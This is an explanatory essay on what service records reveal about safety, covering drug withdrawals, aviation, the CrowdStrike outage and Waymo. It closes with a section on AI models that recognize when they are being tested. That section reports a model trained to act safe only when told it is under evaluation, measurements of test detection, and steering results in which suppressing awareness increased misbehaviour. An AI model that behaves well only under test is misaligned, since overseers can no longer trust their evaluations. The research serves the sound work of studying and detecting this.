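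Researchers can estimate a rate by linking prescription records to hospital and death records, which together show how many people took the drug and how many of them fell ill. But doctors decide who gets which drug, so users and non-users may differ in other ways, as the women in the estrogen studies did.

Regulators can also require a company to run further studies. Of the 110 drugs that the FDA approved from 2009 to 2012, 97 came with at least one such requirement, according to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*. Not all of these requirements produce new evidence from patients. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* found that for 37 of the same 110 drugs, the company neither had to run a new clinical study nor had promised one. A required study may also lack a comparison group, in which case it can't show whether patients on the drug did worse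 than similar patients not taking it. *Analysis of Mandatory Post-Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* reviewed 24 studies from South Korea's program and found that none had a comparison group.

### Years from approval to action

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs until February 2017, all of them approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American label) and the FDA's public safety communications. There were 123 of these events, only three of them withdrawals, and they affected 71 drugs (32%). The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years. Events were about twice as frequent for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants based on surrogate outcomes.

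Most accelerated approvals are for cancer drugs. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers all 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved this way from 2011 to 2020. By April 2025 the agency had taken safety action on 36 of them (69%), after a median of 2.2 years. Two left the market for safety reasons. The 69% is not comparable with the 32% for all drugs, because Mooghali and colleagues also counted ordinary warnings added to a label. They had no comparison group of cancer drugs with standard approval.

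Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, studied drugs withdrawn from the market somewhere in the world, nearly all between 1953 and 2013. They searched regulators' records, textbooks and journals for the dates of each drug's launch, the first report of the harm and the first withdrawal.

| Median interval | All 462 products | Launched after 1960 |
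|---|---|---|
| Launch to first report of the harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The 18-year figure covers only withdrawn drugs, and most drugs never leave the market for safety reasons, so it does not describe a typical drug. The improvement after 1960 is partly an artifact of the sample, because a drug launched in 2000 could be included only if a regulator or company withdrew it within about 13 years, while a drug from 1950 had more than 60. Drugs whose harms doctors reported sooner did not leave the market sooner after the first report, so some of the delay seems to come from deciding to withdraw a drug rather than from detecting the harm.

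The evidence for these withdrawals was often weak. For 71% of the products, the best evidence available beforehand was case reports, which describe individual patients. Countries also reached different conclusions, and 179 of the products were withdrawn in only one country.

Canada's delays look shorter. Lexchin found that 22 of the 528 new drugs approved there from 1990 to 2009 had left the market by October 2013, after a median of 1,271 days, or about three and a half years. One, a synthetic form of the hormone calcitonin, was withdrawn over a cancer risk more than 21 years after approval. Half of the 22 had never carried a serious safety warning.

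Doctors who report a drug's harms sometimes suffer for it. Bennett, Hoque and colleagues (2020), in *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified*, studied 15 drugs and one medical device that had caused severe injuries and led to huge legal settlements. Clinicians first published reports of the harms a median of 7.5 years after approval. Of 18 clinicians, 11 described harm to themselves, including five who said that the manufacturer had threatened them and one who lost a university post. Bennett and colleagues chose the products through their own network, so the numbers do not represent drugs in general, but such cases could discourage other doctors from publishing.

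### Rofecoxib and the heart

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. Older drugs such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2, and can cause stomach ulcers. Rofecoxib mainly blocks COX-2, which spares the stomach.

Merck compared rofecoxib with naproxen in a trial called VIGOR. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, the trial enrolled 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, and rofecoxib roughly halved the number of serious stomach and bowel problems. But 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

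The journal article of November 2000 left out three of the 20 heart attacks. Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), the journal's editors, wrote in *Expression of Concern* that at least two of the article's authors had apparently known about the three cases four and a half months before publication. The signal was still visible without them, since the ratio between the groups fell only from 5 to 4.25, but the omission made the danger look more confined to patients who already needed aspirin for their hearts. Among everyone else, the article's data showed 9 heart attacks against 4, when the full count was 12 against 4.

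VIGOR had no placebo group, so rofecoxib might have caused heart attacks or naproxen might have prevented them. *Reporting bias in medical research* recounts that the VIGOR article credited naproxen. Both explanations had a plausible mechanism. Blood cells called platelets clump together to form clots. Naproxen, like aspirin, reduces thromboxane, which makes platelets clump. Rofecoxib leaves thromboxane alone but reduces prostacyclin, which stops platelets from clumping.

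To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, while aspirin prevents perhaps a quarter to a third. This was a good reason to suspect rofecoxib, but not proof. Because the naproxen group had only four heart attacks, the true rate in the rofecoxib group could have been as low as about 1.7 times the rate in the naproxen group, and naproxen could have produced that difference by preventing 40% of heart attacks. A combination of benefit from naproxen, harm from rofecoxib and chance would also have fitted the data.

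Other evidence did not settle the question. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) describes a pooled analysis of 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients, which found no significant increase in risk compared with placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. Studies of health records had conflicting results. A Canadian study found no increase in heart attacks, a second study found one only in the first 90 days of use, and a third found an increase in heart disease only at high doses. Canada issued a serious safety warning in April 2002, but Lexchin notes that rofecoxib was still the country's tenth most prescribed drug in 2003.

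The answer came from a trial with a different purpose. Merck wanted to know whether rofecoxib could prevent polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The patients did not need a long-term painkiller, so researchers could give half of them a placebo for up to three years, which would have been hard to justify for people with painful arthritis. Bresalier and colleagues reported these results:

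| | Rofecoxib | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,287 | 1,299 |
| Patients with a confirmed clotting event | 46 | 26 |
| Heart attacks | 21 | 9 |
| Clotting events in the first 18 months | 22 | 20 |
| Clotting events after 18 months | 24 | 6 |
| Deaths from any cause | 10 | 10 |

The trial's safety board recommended stopping it about two months early, and Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004 (Nissen 2006, *ADAPT*). The drug had been on sale for more than five years.

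The 2005 article said that the extra risk became apparent after 18 months, and Merck then argued in court that short-term use had been safe. In June 2006 the journal corrected the article because of a statistical error. Prakash (2006) reported that the correction undermined a key part of Merck's defense against thousands of lawsuits. According to NEJM Clinician (2006), the journal's statistical consultant concluded that the data did not show a shorter course to be safe, but Merck stood by its claim. The table supports the consultant's conclusion, because it includes only 42 events in the first 18 months, which are compatible with anything from a reduction in risk of about a third to a doubling. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed most patients for at least a year after treatment and found the data compatible with an early increase in risk.

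Merck or the regulators might have known about the risk sooner. Joseph Ross and colleagues later pooled 30 placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib and calculated that by June 2001 the rate of deaths and clotting events was already 35% higher on the drug, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Merck told MDedge that their methods were flawed, and all of the researchers were or had been consultants for people suing the company. Even so, pooling all the placebo-controlled trials as they finished would have been an obvious way to test the naproxen explanation without a new trial.

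### Common illnesses and new ones

A drug that makes a common illness more common is much harder to catch than one that causes a rare illness. When a 65-year-old has a heart attack, the doctor has little reason to suspect a painkiller, and so is unlikely to report the heart attack as a possible side effect.

Even with health records for a million people, researchers can struggle to tell whether a drug causes a small increase in heart attacks. In the placebo group of the polyp trial, heart attacks occurred at a rate of about 2.7 per 1,000 people a year, so a million similar people would have about 2,700 a year. If a drug raised that number by 10%, the 270 extra cases would be statistically clear, because chance alone would usually move the total by only about 50 (the square root of 2,700). But researchers must also know the expected number to within much less than 10%, because the same excess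 could appear if the drug's users smoke a little more than other people or are slightly older.

Suppose that another drug adds 20 cases a year of a disease that normally affects one person in a million. Even if researchers have underestimated the normal rate by a factor of five, 21 cases will stand out. The first drug harms more than 13 times as many people, but the second is far more likely to be noticed.

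A few patients taking natalizumab, an antibody for multiple sclerosis, developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy. The harm was conspicuous because this brain infection hardly ever affects people with healthy immune systems. *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies* (Hagan, Ender and colleagues, 2021) describes the infection as a highly unexpected event. The manufacturer suspended sales in February 2005, three months after approval, and the drug returned in June 2006 with a boxed warning about the infection.

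Regulators also moved quickly on AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, which the EU authorized on 29 January 2021. The vaccine causes a dangerous clotting disorder in roughly one recipient in 100,000, and more often in younger adults. About 12,000 people had received it in the trials behind the authorization, so those trials had only about an 11% chance of including even one case.

On 11 March the European Medicines Agency said that it had received reports of 30 clotting events of all kinds among nearly 5 million recipients, no more than it would expect without the vaccine. But some doctors had noticed patients with clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, together with a low platelet count. By 15 March Germany had seven reports of clots in these brain veins among 1.6 million recipients, when it expected about one. Seven or more would occur by chance only about once in 12,000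 times. Germany paused use of the vaccine that day, and on 7 April the European agency listed the disorder as a very rare side effect, ten weeks after authorization. Two days later, researchers in Germany, Austria and Norway published evidence that antibodies against a platelet protein caused it, so doctors could test for the disorder and choose suitable treatment.

Detection was fast because millions of people received the vaccine within weeks, each on a known date, and most cases began within three weeks of the injection. Doctors were also watching closely for any illness after a new vaccine.

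The vaccine may have caused more ordinary clots than unusual ones. Among about 280,000 recipients in Denmark and Norway, researchers later counted 59 clots in veins within four weeks, when they expected about 30. Only seven of the 59 were in the veins of the brain. Researchers needed national health records to detect the rest of the excess, and closer medical attention to vaccinated people may explain part of it.

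### Interpreting a large number of warnings

In *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022) studied 214 drugs for rare diseases and found that 69% had some safety-related change to the label. None left the market permanently for safety reasons, and one, the leukemia drug ponatinib, left for two months because of blood clots. The researchers conclude that the FDA acted in time and that patients got useful drugs early. Critics can take similar numbers as a sign that regulators approve drugs too easily.

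Other evidence partly supports this view. Hagan and colleagues found that 14 of the 19 boxed warnings the FDA added to antibody drugs after approval concerned a risk mentioned on an earlier label. Doctors who had read the label knew about those risks, although perhaps not how serious they were. Mooghali and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 cancer drugs whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses had later safety actions, compared with 24 of the other 39. This suggests that regulators find more harm when they look for it, but the FDA may also have asked for these analyses for drugs it already expected to have safety problems.

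The number of safety actions does not show how well surveillance works. In Canada, reports of adverse reactions increased ninefold between 1998 and 2011 while prescriptions only doubled, yet the share of new drugs that later left the market stayed at about 4%. Lexchin points out that surveillance may have improved while approval became less strict, or that neither may have changed. In *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017), Downing said that the American study could not show whether regulators were finding the "right number" of problems, and thought that linking large sets of health records might reveal problems sooner.

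The delay and the number of people harmed in the meantime are better measures. The favorable reading fits natalizumab and the vaccine well, because regulators and companies acted within months and most potential users never faced an unknown risk. It does not fit rofecoxib, which remained widely used for nearly four years after VIGOR's results appeared.

### Conditions for surveillance to work

The number of people harmed before a regulator acts depends heavily on the share of cases that get reported. Suppose the regulator needs ten reports of a reaction before it acts, and doctors report one case in ten. About 100 patients will have the reaction by then, whether it affects one user in 1,000 or one in 100,000. If the reaction looks like an ordinary illness and doctors report only one case in 100, the number rises to about 1,000. Surveillance therefore works best for harms that people notice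 and connect with the drug.

The harm must also be spread over many patients who take the drug at different times, so that early cases can protect later users. When reports linked the vaccine to a clotting disorder, most of the people due to receive it had not yet done so, and governments could offer younger adults a different vaccine.

Finally, the harm has to accumulate slowly enough that withdrawing the drug can still prevent most of it. A long gap between taking the drug and falling ill makes this much harder. If a drug gains a million new users a year and causes cancer five years after the first dose, about five million people will already have taken it when the first cases appear.

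## Service history of aircraft, updated software and driverless cars

A medicine stays the same molecule while it is on sale, so a ten-year-old report of harm is still evidence about what patients take today. But aircraft manufacturers revise their designs, and some software companies release updates several times a day. The service history of such a product, meaning its record in real use, supports predictions only about versions similar to those it covers.

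### Why airliners rarely fail

No test could have shown in advance that airliners would be as reliable as they are. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) attributes this reliability to the way the industry learns from experience.

Downer (2017) had made this argument in *The Aviation Paradox*, starting from the limits of testing. To check an engine, testers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, because frozen birds lose moisture when they thaw. Experts still dispute which birds to use, how many and at what speed. Differences between a test and real flight matter little if an engine is allowed to fail once in 10,000 hours. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to foresee almost every rare combination of circumstances, and Downer thinks that no set of tests and calculations can be that complete.

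According to Downer, the industry gets around this because manufacturers change their designs very little, airliners of similar design fly an enormous number of hours, and investigators look into failures so that engineers can correct the causes. In the 1950s, for instance, two de Havilland Comets, early jet airliners, broke up in flight. Downer recounts that cracks had formed at the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed, and that airliners have had oval windows ever since. If a new airliner closely resembles its predecessors, regulators can expect it to fail about as often as they did. Manufacturers waited for decades of military experience before using electronic flight controls and composite materials in airliners.

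Concorde did not resemble its predecessors, and it made only about 50,000 flights in 27 years. It crashed once, which Downer considers a much worse record than that of ordinary airliners. One crash is weak evidence of this, because an aircraft that crashes once in a million flights would still have about a 5% chance of crashing in its first 50,000. Downer's main point still holds, because so short a record could not have shown that Concorde was safe either.

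Engineers can object that analysis also made new designs safe before they had any service record. The National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) reports that the designers of the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8, both new jets, learned from the Comet and built in fail-safe features. They could apply that lesson to quite different aircraft because they understood how metal cracks. The Boeing 787, the first large airliner built mainly of composites, entered service in 2011 and had no fatal accident until 2025.

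The 787 also had a new kind of battery. Boeing had calculated that these batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but two failed in January 2013, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. Analysis worked well for the structure, where engineers had long experience with the material, but badly for the batteries. Downer seems right that calculations alone cannot justify extreme claims about unfamiliar technology, but goes too far in writing that aviation experts do not approach reliability through tests and models. Engineers who rely on service history also need analysis to establish which changes are small, and Boeing and the FAA misjudged this with the 737 MAX.

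### Longer ocean routes for twin-engine aircraft

American rules once kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. Airlines won approval for longer routes by showing that their engines rarely failed. AOPA's *Turbine Pilot* gives the limit as two to five engine shutdowns per 100,000 hours in service, with stricter limits for longer routes. For flights up to 180 minutes from an airport, the limit was two, and Defense Daily reported that the fleet had about one. The FAA later wrote the practice into regulation in *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007).

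An airline can measure such a rate. Fifty aircraft flying ten hours a day accumulate 365,000 engine hours in a year, so two shutdowns per 100,000 hours would mean about seven a year. Losing both engines is far too rare to measure this way, and its probability has to be calculated. Let r be the shutdown rate per engine hour, T the length of the flight and D the time needed to reach an airport. If the engines fail independently, the probability that one shuts down and the other follows during the diversion is at most about

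2rT × rD = 2r²TD

For an eight-hour flight, a three-hour diversion and the permitted rate, this is about one in 50 million flights. Halving the rate, r, lowers it to one in 200 million, because r is squared.

Contaminated fuel, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on both engines, would violate the assumption that the engines fail independently. Airlines therefore try to avoid having one mechanic do the same job on both engines during the same maintenance visit.

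In 1995 the FAA approved the Boeing 777 for 180-minute routes before it had carried any passengers. Boeing used intensive ground tests and about 1,000 test flights in place of the usual service record. This supports the objection to Downer, although the 777's first engines came from a family that airlines had already used for years.

### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched down without a command from the pilots. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* reports that the autopilot was engaged and the aircraft lost altitude rapidly. The crew diverted to Tampa, and 15 people reported injuries, according to Clyde & Co's *Airbus safety issues demonstrate airlines resilience to minimise disruption* (2025).

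On 28 November, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. The weakness was in the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. In the worst case, an elevator could move far enough to load the structure beyond its strength.

About 6,000 aircraft needed correction, more than half of the A320 family in service. European regulators gave airlines until the first flight on 30 November to correct them and grounded any aircraft that missed the deadline, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. Reuters' *Airbus Issues Major A320 Recall, Threatening Global Flight Disruption* (2025) reports that most aircraft needed to go back to an earlier certified version of the software, which took about two hours. Up to a third might also need new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft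 still needed correction.

The recall fits Downer's account well, since a single incident without a death led to fixes across a whole fleet within days of the announcement. But the announcement came 29 days after the incident. If each affected aircraft flew eight hours a day, the fleet flew about 1.4 million hours in that time. The A320 had been in service since 1988, but that record could not rule out a weakness in newer software that an earlier version evidently did not have.

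### What an update does to the record

Suppose that a program fails once in a billion hours, and that one update in 1,000 introduces a fault that causes a failure every 1,000 hours. The average failure rate just after an update is then about

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a million per hour

This is a thousand times the old rate, and extra hours on the old version would not reduce it. The record of earlier updates is more relevant. If 300 similar updates have caused no serious failure, the rule of three puts an upper bound of 1% on the chance that the next one will.

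CrowdStrike, an American security company, had a good service record for part of its software. Its program runs deep inside Windows and uses frequently updated files of rules to recognize attacks. In February 2024 the company added a new type of rule, and the first four sets of these rules worked. On 19 July it sent out two more, and about 8.5 million computers crashed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost access to their systems.

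The new type of rule was defined with 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the twenty-first, so the program never read it. One of the July rules required a particular value, and the program tried to read past the end of its list. CrowdStrike's automatic checker missed the mistake because it was also written for 21 pieces of data. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed again whenever they restarted, and people had to repair them by hand.

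CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages but sent rule files to all customers at once. If it had first sent the July file to only 1% of the computers that crashed, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the company could have stopped the release. It has since started releasing these files in stages too.

Developers can use the results of each stage to estimate the most damage the next is likely to do. If 10,000 computers run an update for a day without crashing, the upper bound on the crash rate is about 3 in 10,000 per day. If the second stage has 100,000 computers, there should then be no more than about 30 crashes a day. This estimate is reliable only if developers wait long enough for failures to appear and the first group resembles the rest. Staged release would probably not have exposed the A320 fault, which depended on a rare event in the air.

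### Driverless cars and 270 million miles

Waymo, a sister company of Google, carries passengers in driverless cars. The cars use trained neural networks to recognize other road users and predict what they will do, so engineers cannot trace every decision to a rule that someone wrote. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) cites the cars' safety record as validation of how the company builds this AI.

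In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how long a service record driverless cars would need to show they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 3 / (1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show at 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, about 12.5 years. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

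Waymo has now driven roughly the first of these distances by carrying passengers instead of running a test fleet. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
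|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 180 | about 1,020 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 440 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, also found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, according to its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The size of the advantage depends on which crashes researchers count. In San Francisco, Waymo calculates a 90% reduction in injury crashes, while the institute found 35% fewer reportable crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

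The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk in a crash. This cannot explain most of the difference, because Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries.

The record does not yet cover deaths separately. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over this distance, and Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to compare death rates.

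Waymo also pools the miles from all versions of its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warned in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that today's cars may differ from those that drove many of the miles. This problem is manageable for ordinary injuries because Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week. In 10 million miles, human drivers would have about 38 injury crashes and a version as good as Waymo's average would have about seven, so a much worse version would soon be noticeable. But human drivers would have only about two serious-injury crashes in that distance, and a new version could have none by luck.

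Before Waymo releases a new version, it prepares a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting) and does not rely only on the miles driven by earlier versions. The new version's record on the road is then a check on this approval process. A long run of safe releases is evidence that the process works, but CrowdStrike's process had also worked until it released a faulty update in July 2024.

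### Closed lanes and police cars

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company paused driverless freeway rides in its other cities. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that no car hit anything.

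The 82% figure is compatible with these incidents. Waymo's comparison uses crash rates for human drivers on surface streets only, so it is not evidence about freeways. It also counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that enters a closure without hitting anyone.

Even a dangerous weakness can have little effect on such an average. Suppose once every 10 million miles a car meets a kind of road closure it cannot recognize, always drives in, and injures someone one time in ten. Over 270 million miles, this would add about three injury crashes to a total of about 180. Human drivers also enter closures by mistake, but cars running the same software can all repeat one mistake wherever the same situation arises.

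Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, taken corrective measures and gradually resumed service from late July. California's regulators found that its cars kept entering construction zones anyway. Airlines could correct most A320s by going back to an earlier software version, but Waymo needs its system to handle construction zones that can look different every time.

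California's ban on Waymo driving on freeways will last until the company shows that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo already uses closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads before it expands (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). On a closed course, it can stage only the kinds of closures and traffic breaks that its engineers have thought of.

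## Experiments on AI models that recognize tests

AI language models may behave differently in tests than in real use, whereas driverless cars have no known tendency to drive better on a closed course than on a real road. Test scenarios for these models often contain signs of a test, such as an invented company or a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat, and a model may respond to those signs. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or tendency to suspect, that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognized the emissions test, but an AI model can pick up this ability in training without anyone intending it.

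### Policies that look alike under test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what a perfect test record can prove about such a model. The argument uses four definitions:

- A policy gives the probability of each action a, given the conversation so far, h, and any other cue the model can see, z. In symbols, it is π(a | h, z).
- An evaluation regime is a testing procedure that produces a finite set of conversations.
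- A model is evaluation-aware if its policy depends on a cue that correlates with testing. The model needs no concept of a test.
- Two policies are indistinguishable under a regime if they give every possible test record the same probability.

The argument has five steps, and the first three are assumptions:

1. Testers observe the model only in a finite set of conversations.
2. The policies that the model might have include some that depend on z.
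3. They also include two policies that act identically in every test conversation but differently elsewhere. One might be safe everywhere and the other only in tests.
4. The probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the tester's messages and the model's actions, averaged over the cues that occur in tests. Both policies give the same value for every factor.
5. Every test record is therefore equally likely under both policies, so nobody can tell from the record which one the model has.

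Step 3 contains most of the conclusion. The proof would work without step 2, because any finite set of tests leaves some conversations untried. Testers of ordinary software have the same problem and handle it by sampling inputs from the operational profile, the mix of inputs expected in real use. Sampling no longer protects them when a cue lets a model tell tests from real use, which is why evaluation awareness matters.

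The more reliably cues distinguish tests from real use, the more a model's behavior can differ between them. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on this difference from information theory, but a simpler calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose that half of a model's conversations are tests, and that the best possible guesser, seeing everything the model sees, correctly classifies 60% of conversations as tests or real use. The rate of any behavior can then differ between the two by at most 2 × 0.6 − 1, or 20 percentage points. If the guesser is right 99% of the time, the limit is 98 points. Testers can lower this limit by making tests more realistic, even if they know nothing about the model's goals.

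Santos-Grueiro illustrates the result with two simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing lava. The test layouts always had visible guardrails, but only half of the layouts in later use did. One agent always took the safe path. The other took it only where there were plenty of guardrails, and otherwise took a shortcut. Over 100,000 runs, the first agent failed in 0.009% of tests and 0.024% of runs in later use. The second failed in 0.008% of tests but 48% of runs in later use.

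In a second demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to answer every request with a label for refusing if its instructions stated that an evaluation was under way, and with a label for complying otherwise. After training on about 1,500 examples, the model chose the right label for every new request. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. In two-thirds of the cases, it produced no valid label.

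This shows that a language model can have such a policy. Santos-Grueiro trained the model to switch, however, so the result is not evidence that ordinary training produces such a policy, and a switch this fragile would often fail outside the laboratory. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that well-behaved models are deceptive or that behavioral tests are useless. Only experiments can show how often actual models recognize tests and whether they behave differently when they do.

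### How well models recognize tests

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models recognize tests in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The best overall score was 0.83, below the 0.92 that people scored in a simple baseline. For transcripts of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the best score was 0.95.

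*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models on 746 different transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

These scores depend heavily on how researchers ask. GPT-5.4 called almost none of certain transcripts tests when Li and colleagues asked about the likely motivation behind them, but about nine in ten when asked where the same transcripts came from. All the models also tended to classify transcripts written by Claude as real use. A model that can recognize a test may never consider the possibility unless asked.

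Developers therefore also report how often a model mentions unprompted that it may be in a test. These results appear in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Usually another AI model searches the tested model's written reasoning for such remarks. In 2025, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, found them in up to a third of its runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Li and colleagues.

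More recent figures are often higher, though they use different measures. Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of its samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, Forkast reports. Anthropic now examines its own models with interpretability tools as well as reading their written reasoning. It measures the share of transcripts in which internal signs of awareness are connected to a concrete choice by the model. That share was 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

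A model can get better at recognizing tests while mentioning them less often, so relying on its unprompted remarks alone can wrongly suggest that its awareness has fallen. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11% for Opus 4.5. But when the institute asked the models afterward, Opus 4.6 recognized more of the tests than Opus 4.5 did. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, give the increase as 12.5% to 45.5%, while O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, gives it as 72% to 80%.

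### Looking for awareness inside the model

Researchers look for test awareness that a model does not mention by examining its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it computes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Tim Hua and colleagues. One prompt in each pair stated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other stated that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The difference in activations between the two prompts, averaged across the pairs, gives a direction, and the position of a new prompt's activations along that direction gives a score.

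In six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the score separated test questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. A control with random directions indicated that this separation was not a general property of the activations. However, the test questions also differ from ordinary conversations in style, so the direction may partly detect style.

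The score barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation did not exceed 0.19 in any model or layer, and in four of the six models the best result was below that of random directions. If the direction does represent awareness, it has little connection with what these models write.

Interpretability tools for detecting when a model recognizes a test are hard to check, because nobody normally knows which tests a model has recognized if it doesn't say so. Donnelly and colleagues got around this by training Qwen3.5-27B to add the sign § to its answer whenever it recognized a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three kinds of interpretability tool on the activations that came before the sign. The best version of each had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72 across four sets of prompts, and on one set all three performed close to chance.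 The model mostly reacted to obvious exam-style questions, so awareness of subtler tests may be even harder to detect.

### Suppressing the internal signal

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations while it is running, which pushes it toward treating the situation as a test or as real use. Donnelly and colleagues used the § sign to measure the effect. The table gives the percentage of answers with the sign.

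| Prompts | No change | Steered toward "test" | Steered toward "real use" | Instructions say it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 90.6 | 0.1 |
| Trick questions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9 | 100.0 | 79.1 | 0.5 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 37.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Steering nearly eliminated weak suspicion of being tested but left most of the strong recognition. Adding a sentence to the instructions worked better, but this model had been trained to respond to the idea of evaluation, and the sentence might not work on a model that is less likely to treat it as true.

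Anthropic has used steering on its own models to find out whether recognizing a test makes them behave better. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. When Anthropic suppressed features such as the one for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, behaving more like the previous model, Sonnet 4.

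The results for Claude Mythos Preview were more mixed. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the model's system card, suppressing its awareness of being tested made it more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions. It had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, and even the steered model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

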